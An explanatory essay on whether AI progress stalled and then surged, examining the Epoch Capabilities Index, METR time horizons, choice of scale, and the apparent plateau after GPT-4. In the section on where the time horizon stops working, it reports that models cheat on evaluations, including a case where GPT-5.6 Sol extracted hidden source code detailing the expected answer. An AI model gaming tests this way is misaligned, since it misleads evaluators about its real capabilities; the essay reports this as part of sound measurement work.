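# Did AI progress stall and then surge? How to test the claim, and what agentic product releases add to it

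## What the claim says and what it would take for it to be true

People often say that artificial intelligence (AI) stood still for years and then leapt ahead. They mostly mean large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which learn from very large amounts of text and write text in reply. They disagree about when the leap happened. Some date it to the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in early 2023, others to late 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that work through a problem at length before they answer, and others to the end of 2025, when programmers began to hand whole jobs to software agents. The date matters when testing the claim, because a steep rise through 2023 would support the earliest date but count against any version that treats 2023 as a lull.

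The start-up founder Matt Shumer stated the claim plainly in *Something big is happening in AI* (February 2026). He described years of steady improvement, a much faster pace from 2025, and then a moment early in 2026 when "something clicked". He compared that moment to noticing that the water around you has been rising and is now at your chest. The comparison doesn't suit a leap well, since the water may have risen steadily and only the noticing is sudden.

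Andrej Karpathy, formerly the head of AI at Tesla, wrote more bluntly that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", and he denied that the change had been gradual. Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage on his blog the same month. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, Karpathy had been a sceptic as recently as October 2025.

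### The basic terms

A capability is something a system can do, such as fixing a bug in a program or solving a competition mathematics problem. Researchers usually measure capabilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that they can compare models. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* likens the older benchmarks to standardised exams in subjects such as mathematics and law. SWE-Bench is closer to a job, because an AI system has to fix real problems in open-source software.

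The frontier is the best performance that any model has reached by a given date. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, draws it through the models that scored strictly higher than every earlier release. A new model that doesn't beat the earlier ones leaves the frontier unchanged, so the curve can flatten but never fall. A plateau is a period in which the curve rises much more slowly than before or after.

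A reasoning model is trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and o3, both from late 2024, were the first of this type. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, so that it can open a file, run a program, read the error message and try again. An agentic product, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or Claude Cowork, combines a model with a harness to carry out multi-step work on a user's files, code or applications. A better harness can get more work done even if the model stays the same.

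### Three versions of the claim

The broadest form of the claim is that AI went nowhere for about a decade, until ChatGPT and GPT-4. Few experts would put it so flatly, but it is a common impression, and an understandable one among people whose first contact with AI was a chatbot. If it were right, measures going back to the early 2010s would stay level for years and then rise steeply around 2023. Henshall (2023), in *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, described those ten years as a time of rapid development, with a victory over a champion Go player in 2016 and large gains in image and speech recognition. Developers had also been putting much more computation into training since about 2010. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, told Henshall that people had realised around then that bigger models did not bring the diminishing returns most of the field expected.

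AI progress also looked sudden to outsiders before ChatGPT. James Somers's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (MIT Technology Review, 2017) describes how AI seemed to the outside world to advance suddenly in 2012, when a neural network from Toronto beat the best existing systems at recognising images. The network relied on backpropagation, a method from 1986 that works out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error and adjusts the connection to reduce that error. Computers took 26 years to become fast enough for the method to work well.

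The same article contains an early suggestion that AI progress might plateau. Somers argued that the AI of the day was deep learning and that deep learning was backpropagation, then asked whether researchers had already got nearly everything they could out of it. *Deep Learning, A critical appraisal* (Marcus, 2018) quotes François Chollet, a Google researcher, who said in December 2017 that the field had entered "diminishing returns territory" on most of the problems that deep learning had transformed, naming vision and speech.

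Somers's plateau depended on backpropagation being exhausted. The method was far from exhausted, since developers went on to train GPT-4 and its successors with it. Chollet's remark was narrower. It could be correct about vision and speech without applying to language, where the next large gains came, because a field can stall on the tasks people are watching while it advances on others.

A more careful version of the claim limits the flat stretch to 2023 and early 2024, the year or so after GPT-4. The journalist Garrison Lovely held this view in June 2024, when he wrote that he had seen only marginal improvements since GPT-4. He withdrew it in early 2025, in Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, mainly because of the reasoning models. The top score on a verified edition of SWE-Bench had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year, and scores on one very hard mathematics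 benchmark had risen from 2% to 25% within months. Lovely thought people generally had the impression of a stall because most of them don't do graduate-level science and so had no reason to notice the improvement.

For this version to hold, the frontier must have been nearly level from early 2023 into 2024, then jumped or begun to rise faster around the time of the first reasoning models. If those models were the cause, the upturn should also be clearest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can train on the results. Epoch AI found evidence for the upturn on three of the four measures it examined. Reasoning models brought a one-off rise, followed by a trend roughly two to three times as steep as that of other models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. These findings don't establish the stall, because progress could have been fast even before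 its pace doubled or tripled.

The most recent version of the claim places the surge in late 2025 and attributes it to work agents. Karpathy's statement and the last part of Shumer's are both examples. For this version to be true, progress must have sped up around December 2025, beyond any gain the reasoning models had already brought. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published a measurement of recent acceleration in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks close to twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

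The result of such a comparison depends on the earlier period, called the baseline window. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized METR's result as a pace around twice that of a year ago, which omits the window. Most of METR's window falls after the arrival of the reasoning models, so a doubling against it would be a second acceleration rather than the first one counted again. But according to Infobae, METR also cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make an ordinary pace look fast by comparison.

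Anthropic's safety policy avoids that problem. It sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. Because the comparison is with the fastest earlier rate, recovering from a slow year would not be enough to qualify.

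### Level jump, slope change and steady exponential growth

"Surge" and "leap" can describe at least three different shapes of progress. The table illustrates each with an invented series of time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task that the best model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

| Year | Steady exponential growth (minutes) | Level jump (minutes) | Slope change (minutes) |
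|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 64 | 32 |
| 5 | 32 | 128 | 128 |
| 6 | 64 | 256 | 512 |

Steady exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal period, here by two each year. The number of minutes added grows every year, but the growth rate stays constant. This kind of growth has no point where it suddenly speeds up, though in everyday speech "exponential" often means "suddenly very fast".

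A level jump is a one-off rise above the earlier trend, after which the old pace may resume. For example, a horizon that normally doubles every year might grow eightfold in year 4 and then go back to doubling. From then on, it would stay two years ahead of the old trend. Analysts call such a jump a discontinuity when it is large measured in years of progress at the earlier rate.

With a slope change, the growth rate shifts and stays shifted. The horizon quadruples every year from year 4, so it is one year ahead of the old trend in year 4, two years ahead in year 5 and three years ahead in year 6. Of the two departures, this one matters more for forecasting, because the lead keeps growing for as long as the new rate lasts.

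Suppose a person tries the best available system only in years 0, 3 and 6. Under steady growth, the horizon gains 7 minutes between the first two visits and 56 between the last two, so that person will sincerely report that AI progress was slow and then surged. The second gain is 248 minutes under a level jump and 504 under a slope change, and the person would report much the same thing with more excitement. Someone who looks only in years 3 and 5 cannot distinguish a jump from a slope change, because the horizon goes from 8 minutes to 128 in both cases. Looking in year 4 or year 6 as well would distinguish them.

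In *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, Mollick (2026) looked back over the time between his two books on AI. He wrote that AI could do a four-minute task in 2024 and a 17-hour task in April 2026. The second task is about 255 times as long, and a person who read only the two books would find the difference enormous. Yet Mollick also called the gains on METR's measure startlingly regular, with eight doublings between GPT-4 and the point where METR could no longer measure reliably.

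On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, steady exponential growth makes a straight line, a level jump makes a step between two parallel lines, and a slope change makes a bend. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued for a bend, with growth rising from about three times a year before 2024 to about ten times a year. That would mean the doubling time fell from between seven and eight months to between three and four. Growth is exponential on both sides of the bend, so observing that AI progress is exponential doesn't show whether it sped up.

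Real series are also much noisier than invented ones, especially at the recent end. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. At a threefold gain per year, that range covers more than two years of progress. Any attempt to locate a bend in December 2025 has to rely on estimates this uncertain.

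### Two questions inside one claim

The claim combines two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether frontier AI systems began to improve faster, on a fixed measure, than they had during a stated baseline period. The second is whether the thing being measured changed, so that people are comparing one kind of object in 2023 with another kind in 2026.

There is good reason to suspect that impressions of a surge mix better models with other changes. Mollick describes how he would once have guided a chatbot through each step of making a set of charts. In October 2026, he instead gave a few sentences of suggestions to an "orchestrator" agent, which assigned work to other agents and finished in minutes. His comparison combines the effects of a better model, a more elaborate harness and a different way of working. Switching from free to paid tools can also look like a surge. Shumer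 estimated in February 2026 that the free versions of AI tools were over a year behind the paid ones, so someone who starts paying would see more than a year of progress in an afternoon, even if the frontier had not moved.

Adoption can also change abruptly. Rob Wiblin, in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, wrote in a February 2026 update that he did not think anyone yet knew whether the underlying technology had sped up. He suggested that the models had perhaps become useful enough for ordinary workplaces to deploy, and that a burst of adoption can feel like faster progress even when the product improves at a steady rate. If so, Karpathy's report could be accurate about his own work without being evidence that AI progress accelerated.

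Benchmark tasks may differ from the work that people care about. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also reports that the gap is widening, with OpenAI's internal figure growing much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. For the question of pace, the widening matters more than the size of the gap, because two quantities with a constant ratio grow equally fast. If the gap is in fact widening, a real surge on the benchmarks could still overstate the change in research work.

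Any test of the claim has to start with a measure that would show a change of pace. The next steps are to check whether the plateau existed, rule out the ways steady progress can look like a jump, and fit trends that distinguish a jump from a change of slope. Product releases and possible causes come after that, because an acceleration should be established before it is explained. METR's assessment of Anthropic provides a way to follow these steps at a single company, and the gaps in that assessment help show which further data would settle the question.

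## Choosing a measure that can show a change of pace

To show a change of pace, a measure has to cover several years in the same units, and a single benchmark rarely does. The Massive Multitask Language Understanding test (MMLU), a multiple-choice exam in subjects from history to genetics, is a good example because its useful life is over. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the scores. When MMLU came out in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% and the older GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

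Measured by MMLU alone, AI progress appears to surge up to GPT-4 and then nearly stop for two years. Scores in those two years would look much the same whether or not the systems were still improving. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models. Benchmarks also fail to separate models at the minimum score, since, as Epoch AI points out, a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%.

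Steady progress produces an S-shaped curve on a test whose scores have a floor and a ceiling. Suppose that ability rises by the same amount every year and that the yearly scores on a test are 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The gains are 10, 38, 38 and 10 points, so progress seems to speed up and then slow down although its pace never changed. Switching to a harder test doesn't solve the problem. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a successor to MMLU, rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026, but nobody knows how many MMLU points that gain equals. Most of the argument about pace relies on two measures that get around this, one by linking many benchmarks together and the other by grading tasks by how long they take people.

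### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each AI model a single score, estimated from its results on many benchmarks, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare pupils who had sat different papers. The central formula is:

expected score = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's steepness. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

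Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates steepness with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a steepness of 0.21, so a model's score rises from 20% to 80% with a gain of about 13 ECI points. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a steepness of 0.08, so the same rise takes about 35 points. The steeper benchmark separates models of similar ability better, but it saturates sooner.

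Overlap between benchmarks links old models to new ones. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a steepness of 0.1. An old model scores 50% on the easy one and a middle model scores 88%, which the formula converts into a gap of 20 points. On the hard benchmark, the middle model scores 12% and a new model scores 50%, another gap of 20 points. The new model is therefore 40 points above the old one, even if the two never took the same test.

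Nobody knows the difficulties or steepnesses beforehand, so a computer looks for the values that best reproduce all the scores at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. They gave the computer no release dates or training computation figures, so the upward trend they found is not built into the method.

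The scores alone don't fix the scale. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving every steepness. Epoch therefore sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 and places everything else relative to those two. Those two values have no uncertainty because Epoch chose them, and every other model's 90% interval describes its position relative to them.

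The uncertainty of the trend matters more for judging pace than the uncertainty of any one model's score. Ho and colleagues estimated that the frontier rose by 0.55 a year in their original units, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67, so even with the whole series the rate is uncertain by about a fifth in either direction. They also used artificial data to test how well the index would reveal a sudden doubling of the rate. With moderate noise, their procedure detected the doubling within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the artificial histories that contained none. They therefore recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation.

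A single score also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark, and that several did worse on a test that involves images, where Google's Gemini models did better. The mix of benchmarks therefore affects which models appear to be ahead. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single ability with four, partly because a single scale of difficulty can't represent benchmarks that are trivial for people but hard for AI models.

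Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, but they can't be used to check whether reasoning models sped up those fields first. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales both indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. As a result, they can't show whether a field has advanced faster than others over the years, though they can show a one-off jump within it.

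### METR's time horizon

METR's measure is based on how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. Professionals with about five years' experience on average made timed attempts at most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average suited to quantities that differ by multiples. Researchers estimated the length of tasks that had no successful timed attempt.

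AI models then attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The number β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The formula is the same as the ECI's, except that difficulty is the logarithm of the time people take to do the task, rather than a value Epoch infers from AI models' scores.

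Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. These figures imply a β close to 1, which makes the odds of success h divided by t. The odds are therefore two to one (67%) on a task half as long as the 50% horizon and one to two (33%) on a task twice as long.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts new results, explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though it is often mistaken for the time a model can work on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's success rate also varies between tasks close to its 50% horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed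 at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Where the time horizon stops working

The measure needs tasks that the best models fail, and METR is running out of them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the enlarged suite has 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. No task is longer than 30 hours, and METR now considers readings above 16 hours unreliable. Coverage was thin even before the best models reached that range. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025.

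With so few long tasks, each one strongly affects the estimate. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20.

The shape of the fitted curve also affects the estimated time horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes an experiment in which the analyst changed the same model's results to show success on every task under 15 minutes. Although this strictly improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper, so it dropped to 50% at a shorter task length.

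Until 3 March 2026, METR mistakenly made its curves too shallow because its calculation penalized large values of β. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. That change is small compared with the uncertainty in a single reading, but it matters for a claim about pace because the error had inflated the newest models' horizons most, making the recent trend look steeper than it was.

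Other reasonable changes tend to have a similar effect. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%, to about seven hours, while most models' estimates changed by 5–10%. The task lengths are also noisy, with METR estimating that 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four of the true length. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimates, because the highest values in noisy data usually are. Correcting for this might lower the estimate for Opus 4.6 by another 25–40%, though METR stresses that this figure is very uncertain. The correction did not substantially change the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5.

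Models can also cheat, by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids, and adding more tasks would not solve this problem. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its standard harness. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's measured result depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts.

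| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

From top to bottom, the estimate grows more than twentyfold, or over four doublings, with no change in the model. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the existing frontier, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. METR therefore relied partly on the trend to interpret a measurement that should have been used to test it.

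These weaknesses affect short comparisons more than long ones. Kwa and colleagues point out that errors in the horizons are highly correlated across models. If the suite contains unusually easy two-hour tasks, every model's horizon will be too long, but the slope will be less distorted than the levels. Changing the suite can still change the slope, though. When METR enlarged it, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

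Over a year or so, noise in time-horizon estimates can hide real progress. According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique of the measure, METR's intervals for GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) overlap substantially, although users found the later model plainly better. The more careful version of the claim places its plateau in this period, so a lull would be hard to confirm or rule out from time horizons alone.

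### Capability has no natural y-axis

Even if the measurements were perfect, one could object to the claim that the pace of AI progress doubled, because it isn't clear what the chart's vertical axis should be. Few people would dispute that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4, or GPT-4 than GPT-3. But test results don't determine which of those two steps was larger, and this matters because the claim that progress sped up is about the size of the steps.

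Some changes of scale are harmless. Converting minutes to hours divides every slope by 60, and moving the zero point changes no slope at all, so the ratio between a later slope and an earlier one stays the same. Epoch's arbitrary anchors at 130 and 150 therefore do no damage to comparisons of pace. A curved change of scale, such as taking logarithms, stretches some parts of the axis more than others, and then the ratio changes. An invented series shows how far:

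| Year | Time horizon (minutes) | Doublings since year 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 2 |
| 2 | 160 | 4 |
| 3 | 320 | 5 |
| 4 | 640 | 6 |

The horizon grew by 75 minutes a year over the first two years and by 240 minutes a year over the next two, so progress measured in minutes became 3.2 times as fast. Measured in doublings, progress became half as fast, because the horizon went from doubling twice a year to once a year. Both measures can be charted correctly, but the line gets steeper after year 2 on an ordinary chart and flatter on a logarithmic one.

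The ECI has the same problem, because its units come from the logistic curve. On any one benchmark, the formula treats a rise from 50% to 73% as the same gain in ability as a rise from 88% to 95%. A different S-shaped curve might fit such noisy scores about as well but would space the models differently. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the scale linear, meaning that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. For example, when Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so the same systems could show a steady rise in ECI and exponential growth in time horizon.

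Using a different S-curve would probably not change the broad trend. The assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, only shifted or stretched, is more doubtful. There is no strong reason to expect general ability to relate to scores on chess puzzles exactly as it relates to scores on programming jobs. If newer benchmarks respond to ability differently from older ones, the difference can distort the models' ability estimates and look like a change in their rate of improvement.

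### Whether forecasts and outcomes can fix the scale

A practical reply is to choose the scale that makes the best predictions. If progress on some scale has followed a straight line for years, and the line has correctly predicted the results of new models, then a later departure from it is evidence of a change of pace, even if the scale isn't a natural one.

Time horizons pass part of this test when expressed as logarithms. METR found that an exponential trend fitted models from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. Lee's figures allow a rough check on what came later. GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023, and o1 had one of 40 minutes in December 2024. A straight line through those two points would reach about 64 minutes by February 2026 if drawn in minutes, and about three hours if drawn in logarithms. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released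 that month, was 12 hours, which is about four times the logarithmic forecast and 11 times the one in minutes.

Lee notes that Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. If raw hours measured capability directly, those two months would have brought as much progress as the whole history of AI before them. The logarithmic scale is more plausible. Even on that scale the frontier was ahead of the forecast, since the bottom of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is five hours and the prediction was three. But two noisy starting points are a weak basis for a trend, so this is only a hint of acceleration.

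Choosing a scale because past progress looks straight on it is somewhat circular, since this makes the earlier pace constant by design. A later bend would still show that the earlier pattern no longer held. But a short baseline can look nearly straight on several scales, which then lead to different predictions. Ho and colleagues extended the frontier's trend from the start of September 2024, a date they chose as the least favourable one, and found that it slightly underestimated progress over the next year, probably because of reasoning models. Switching to a mildly curved scale might remove a miss that small, but would be much less likely to remove a large and lasting one.

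Real-world outcomes could be a better measure, because hours of work and sums of money have units of their own. Time horizons would carry over to real work if it were harder than the test tasks only by some constant factor, and there is some evidence that it is. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code, and AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. Kwa and colleagues also rated tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but on tasks under an hour their success rate rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the less messy group.

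That evidence covers only relatively tidy real work. No task in the study had more than 8 of the 16 kinds of messiness, while writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. The widening gap that Naam reported between benchmark horizons and OpenAI's internal data is also evidence against a constant factor. Revenue isn't a reliable measure either, since it can jump when more firms adopt the same models. Outcomes can show whether a benchmark gain mattered, but so far they haven't shown which measure of progress to use. A claim that progress is "twice as fast" needs a unit to be definite, such as doublings of the time horizon per year or ECI points per year.

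### Why two indices are not two independent witnesses

The ECI and the time horizon agree well. Ho and colleagues took about 60% of the models that had both scores and fitted a line to predict the logarithm of the time horizon from ability. When they tested it on the rest, the line explained 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85), compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Both measures also point to a similar speedup from 2024, by a factor of 1.95 on the ECI and about 1.75 on the time horizon.

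Both measures test many of the same AI models, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. If developers concentrate on programming and mathematics, both measures will rise even if other abilities lag. Indices that also share benchmarks are even less independent. Epoch builds its mathematics and software versions of the ECI from subsets of the general index's tests, so their agreement with the general index adds little evidence.

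Both measures could show a misleading upward bend because of the tests they use. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around the time of the first reasoning models. If those tests separate recent models more sharply than the older tests did, and the common curve doesn't fully allow for it, steady progress could look like an acceleration on the ECI. In METR's suite, Kwa and colleagues saw success rates jump at the boundary between tasks lasting seconds and tasks of a minute or more. Models that moved from the short tasks to the long ones could produce a similar bend there.

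One check suggests that the overall growth does not come from joining the shorter tasks to the longer ones. Using only the longer tasks and models from 2023 onwards, Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of 191 days, close to the 212 days from the full set since 2019. But that check included only two models from 2023, too few to show whether the pace changed in 2024. Tasks written before the reasoning models existed, or records of ordinary work not designed as a test, would provide more independent evidence than a second index built from the same kinds of task.

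## Checking whether there was a plateau

A surge has to follow a slow period, and people usually mean either the ten years before ChatGPT or the year or so after GPT-4. The two periods have to be tested with different evidence, because neither the ECI nor the time horizon goes back to 2012.

### The decade before ChatGPT

No single score covers 2012 to 2019, so the record for those years consists of milestones and estimates of training compute, the amount of computation used to train a system. The milestones begin with the Toronto image-recognition network in 2012 and DeepMind's Go victory with AlphaGo in 2016. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design used in the GPT models. GPT-3 came out in 2020 and could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples. Later that year, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory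 experiments determine them.

Almost any decade of computing offers an impressive list of achievements, and there is no common unit for comparing ones such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold. Training compute, however, can be measured. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) covers 121 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. Before deep learning, training compute doubled every 17 to 29 months, roughly in step with improvements in computer chips. Afterwards it doubled every 4 to 9 months. Over ten years, compute would grow by a factor of 18 to 130 at the older rates and by a factor of 10,000 to a billion at the newer ones. The trend steepened around 2010 without any visible jump.

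Evidence from the time suggests that using more compute was improving AI systems, although a field could in principle use more and more of it for little gain. In *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?*, Booth (2024) describes how researchers at the Chinese company Baidu showed in 2017 that more data and computing power improved image, speech and text systems by predictable amounts. Developers were also getting more out of each unit of compute. Henshall cites an estimate that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months.

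Direct measurement starts in 2019. Epoch AI reproduces an older set of METR's time horizons, in which GPT-2 manages tasks of about 2 seconds, GPT-3 (2020) 9 seconds and GPT-4 (March 2023) a little over 5 minutes. METR's newer figure for GPT-4 is about 4 minutes. GPT-2's value is very rough, with an interval of zero to 8 seconds, so GPT-3 is a safer starting point. Epoch AI calculates that the horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That is a doubling about every six and a half months, so these figures don't show a stall between the two models.

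AI's usefulness to the public did lag. A system that succeeds half the time on nine-second tasks saves little work, even after its horizon has quadrupled. Most people also couldn't try the best language models. Of those from late 2021 and 2022, Epoch AI lists DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla and Google's GLaM and PaLM as unreleased. OpenAI offered GPT-3.5 to developers from March 2022, but the public got a version of it only when ChatGPT appeared that November, so several years of progress reached them at once.

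### The flat year after GPT-4

The case for a lull after GPT-4 is much better. The table lists the models without reasoning training that set a new record on the ECI, according to Epoch AI in September 2026. It leaves out two minor records from the winter of 2024–25. The last column gives values from the straight line that Epoch fitted through the whole series.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval | Fitted line |
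|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | 123.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 | 129.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April version) | April 2024 | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 | 129.9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 | 130.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | set by Epoch | 131.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (updated) | September 2024 | 132.7 | 128.5–133.8 | 132.8 |
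| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | October 2024 | 134.3 | 129.9–138.7 | 133.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 | 135.6 |

The frontier gained 0.3 points in the first year and then 3.5 points in under four months. An earlier edition of the scores, which Epoch AI used in December 2025, shows nearly the same pattern, with 125.8 for GPT-4, 126.6 for Claude 3 Opus and 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In both editions, the flat stretch lasted about a year and ended in the spring of 2024, so OpenAI's first reasoning models, released that September, can't have ended it.

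Time horizons also show a slow stretch, but it ended in June 2024. In METR's older values, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023. A November 2023 version reached 8.6 minutes, but Claude 3 Opus and the April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo were both at about 6.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then reached 18.7 minutes in June. Up to May 2024, the horizon had grown very little in over a year. With June included, it doubled about every eight and a half months from GPT-4 onwards, only a little slower than METR's long-run estimate of seven. The intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely overlap in these values, so the gain was probably real.

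### Was GPT-4 early, or was everyone else slow?

GPT-4 stayed at the top of the ECI for about a year. Epoch AI points out that the next-longest stay, by o1, was a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took it, with a median stay of about seven weeks. The article suggests that GPT-4 may have been an outlier when it came out, or that competition may have been weaker then. A third possibility is that progress at the frontier slowed down.

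GPT-4 sits about 3 points above the fitted line, which climbs about 6.4 points a year, so it arrived about half a year early. That would account for about half of the year it spent in the lead. The estimate is somewhat circular, though, because Epoch fitted the line to data that included GPT-4 and the flat year that followed. If the underlying trend were faster, GPT-4's head start would be shorter and the slowdown worse.

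There is also some doubt about GPT-4's score. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's June 2023 update of the model at 121.9, more than 4 points below the March original. The update may have made the model worse at these tests, or the March score may be too high. The two intervals overlap, and when Epoch AI compared generations of GPT models, it could not obtain results for the March version on three of the benchmarks it wanted to use. If the June score is closer to the truth for both versions, the rise from there to Claude 3.5 Sonnet a year later is 8 points, and there is no plateau. Because the plateau depends so heavily on its first point, which is well known for being high, it deserves some suspicion.

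Meanwhile the rest of the field was improving quickly. In May 2023 Google's PaLM 2-L scored 114.7. Anthropic's Claude 2 reached 119.5 in July, and Claude 3 Opus reached 126.5 the following February. That is about 12 points in nine and a half months, or 15 points a year, although the interval for PaLM 2-L alone is 21 points wide. These gains don't show up in the frontier because it includes only the top score at any given time. They do explain how 2023 could feel hectic to people who followed the whole industry but static to people who already had GPT-4. However, catching up is usually easier than leading, so rapid progress by rivals doesn't mean that OpenAI could have moved as fast.

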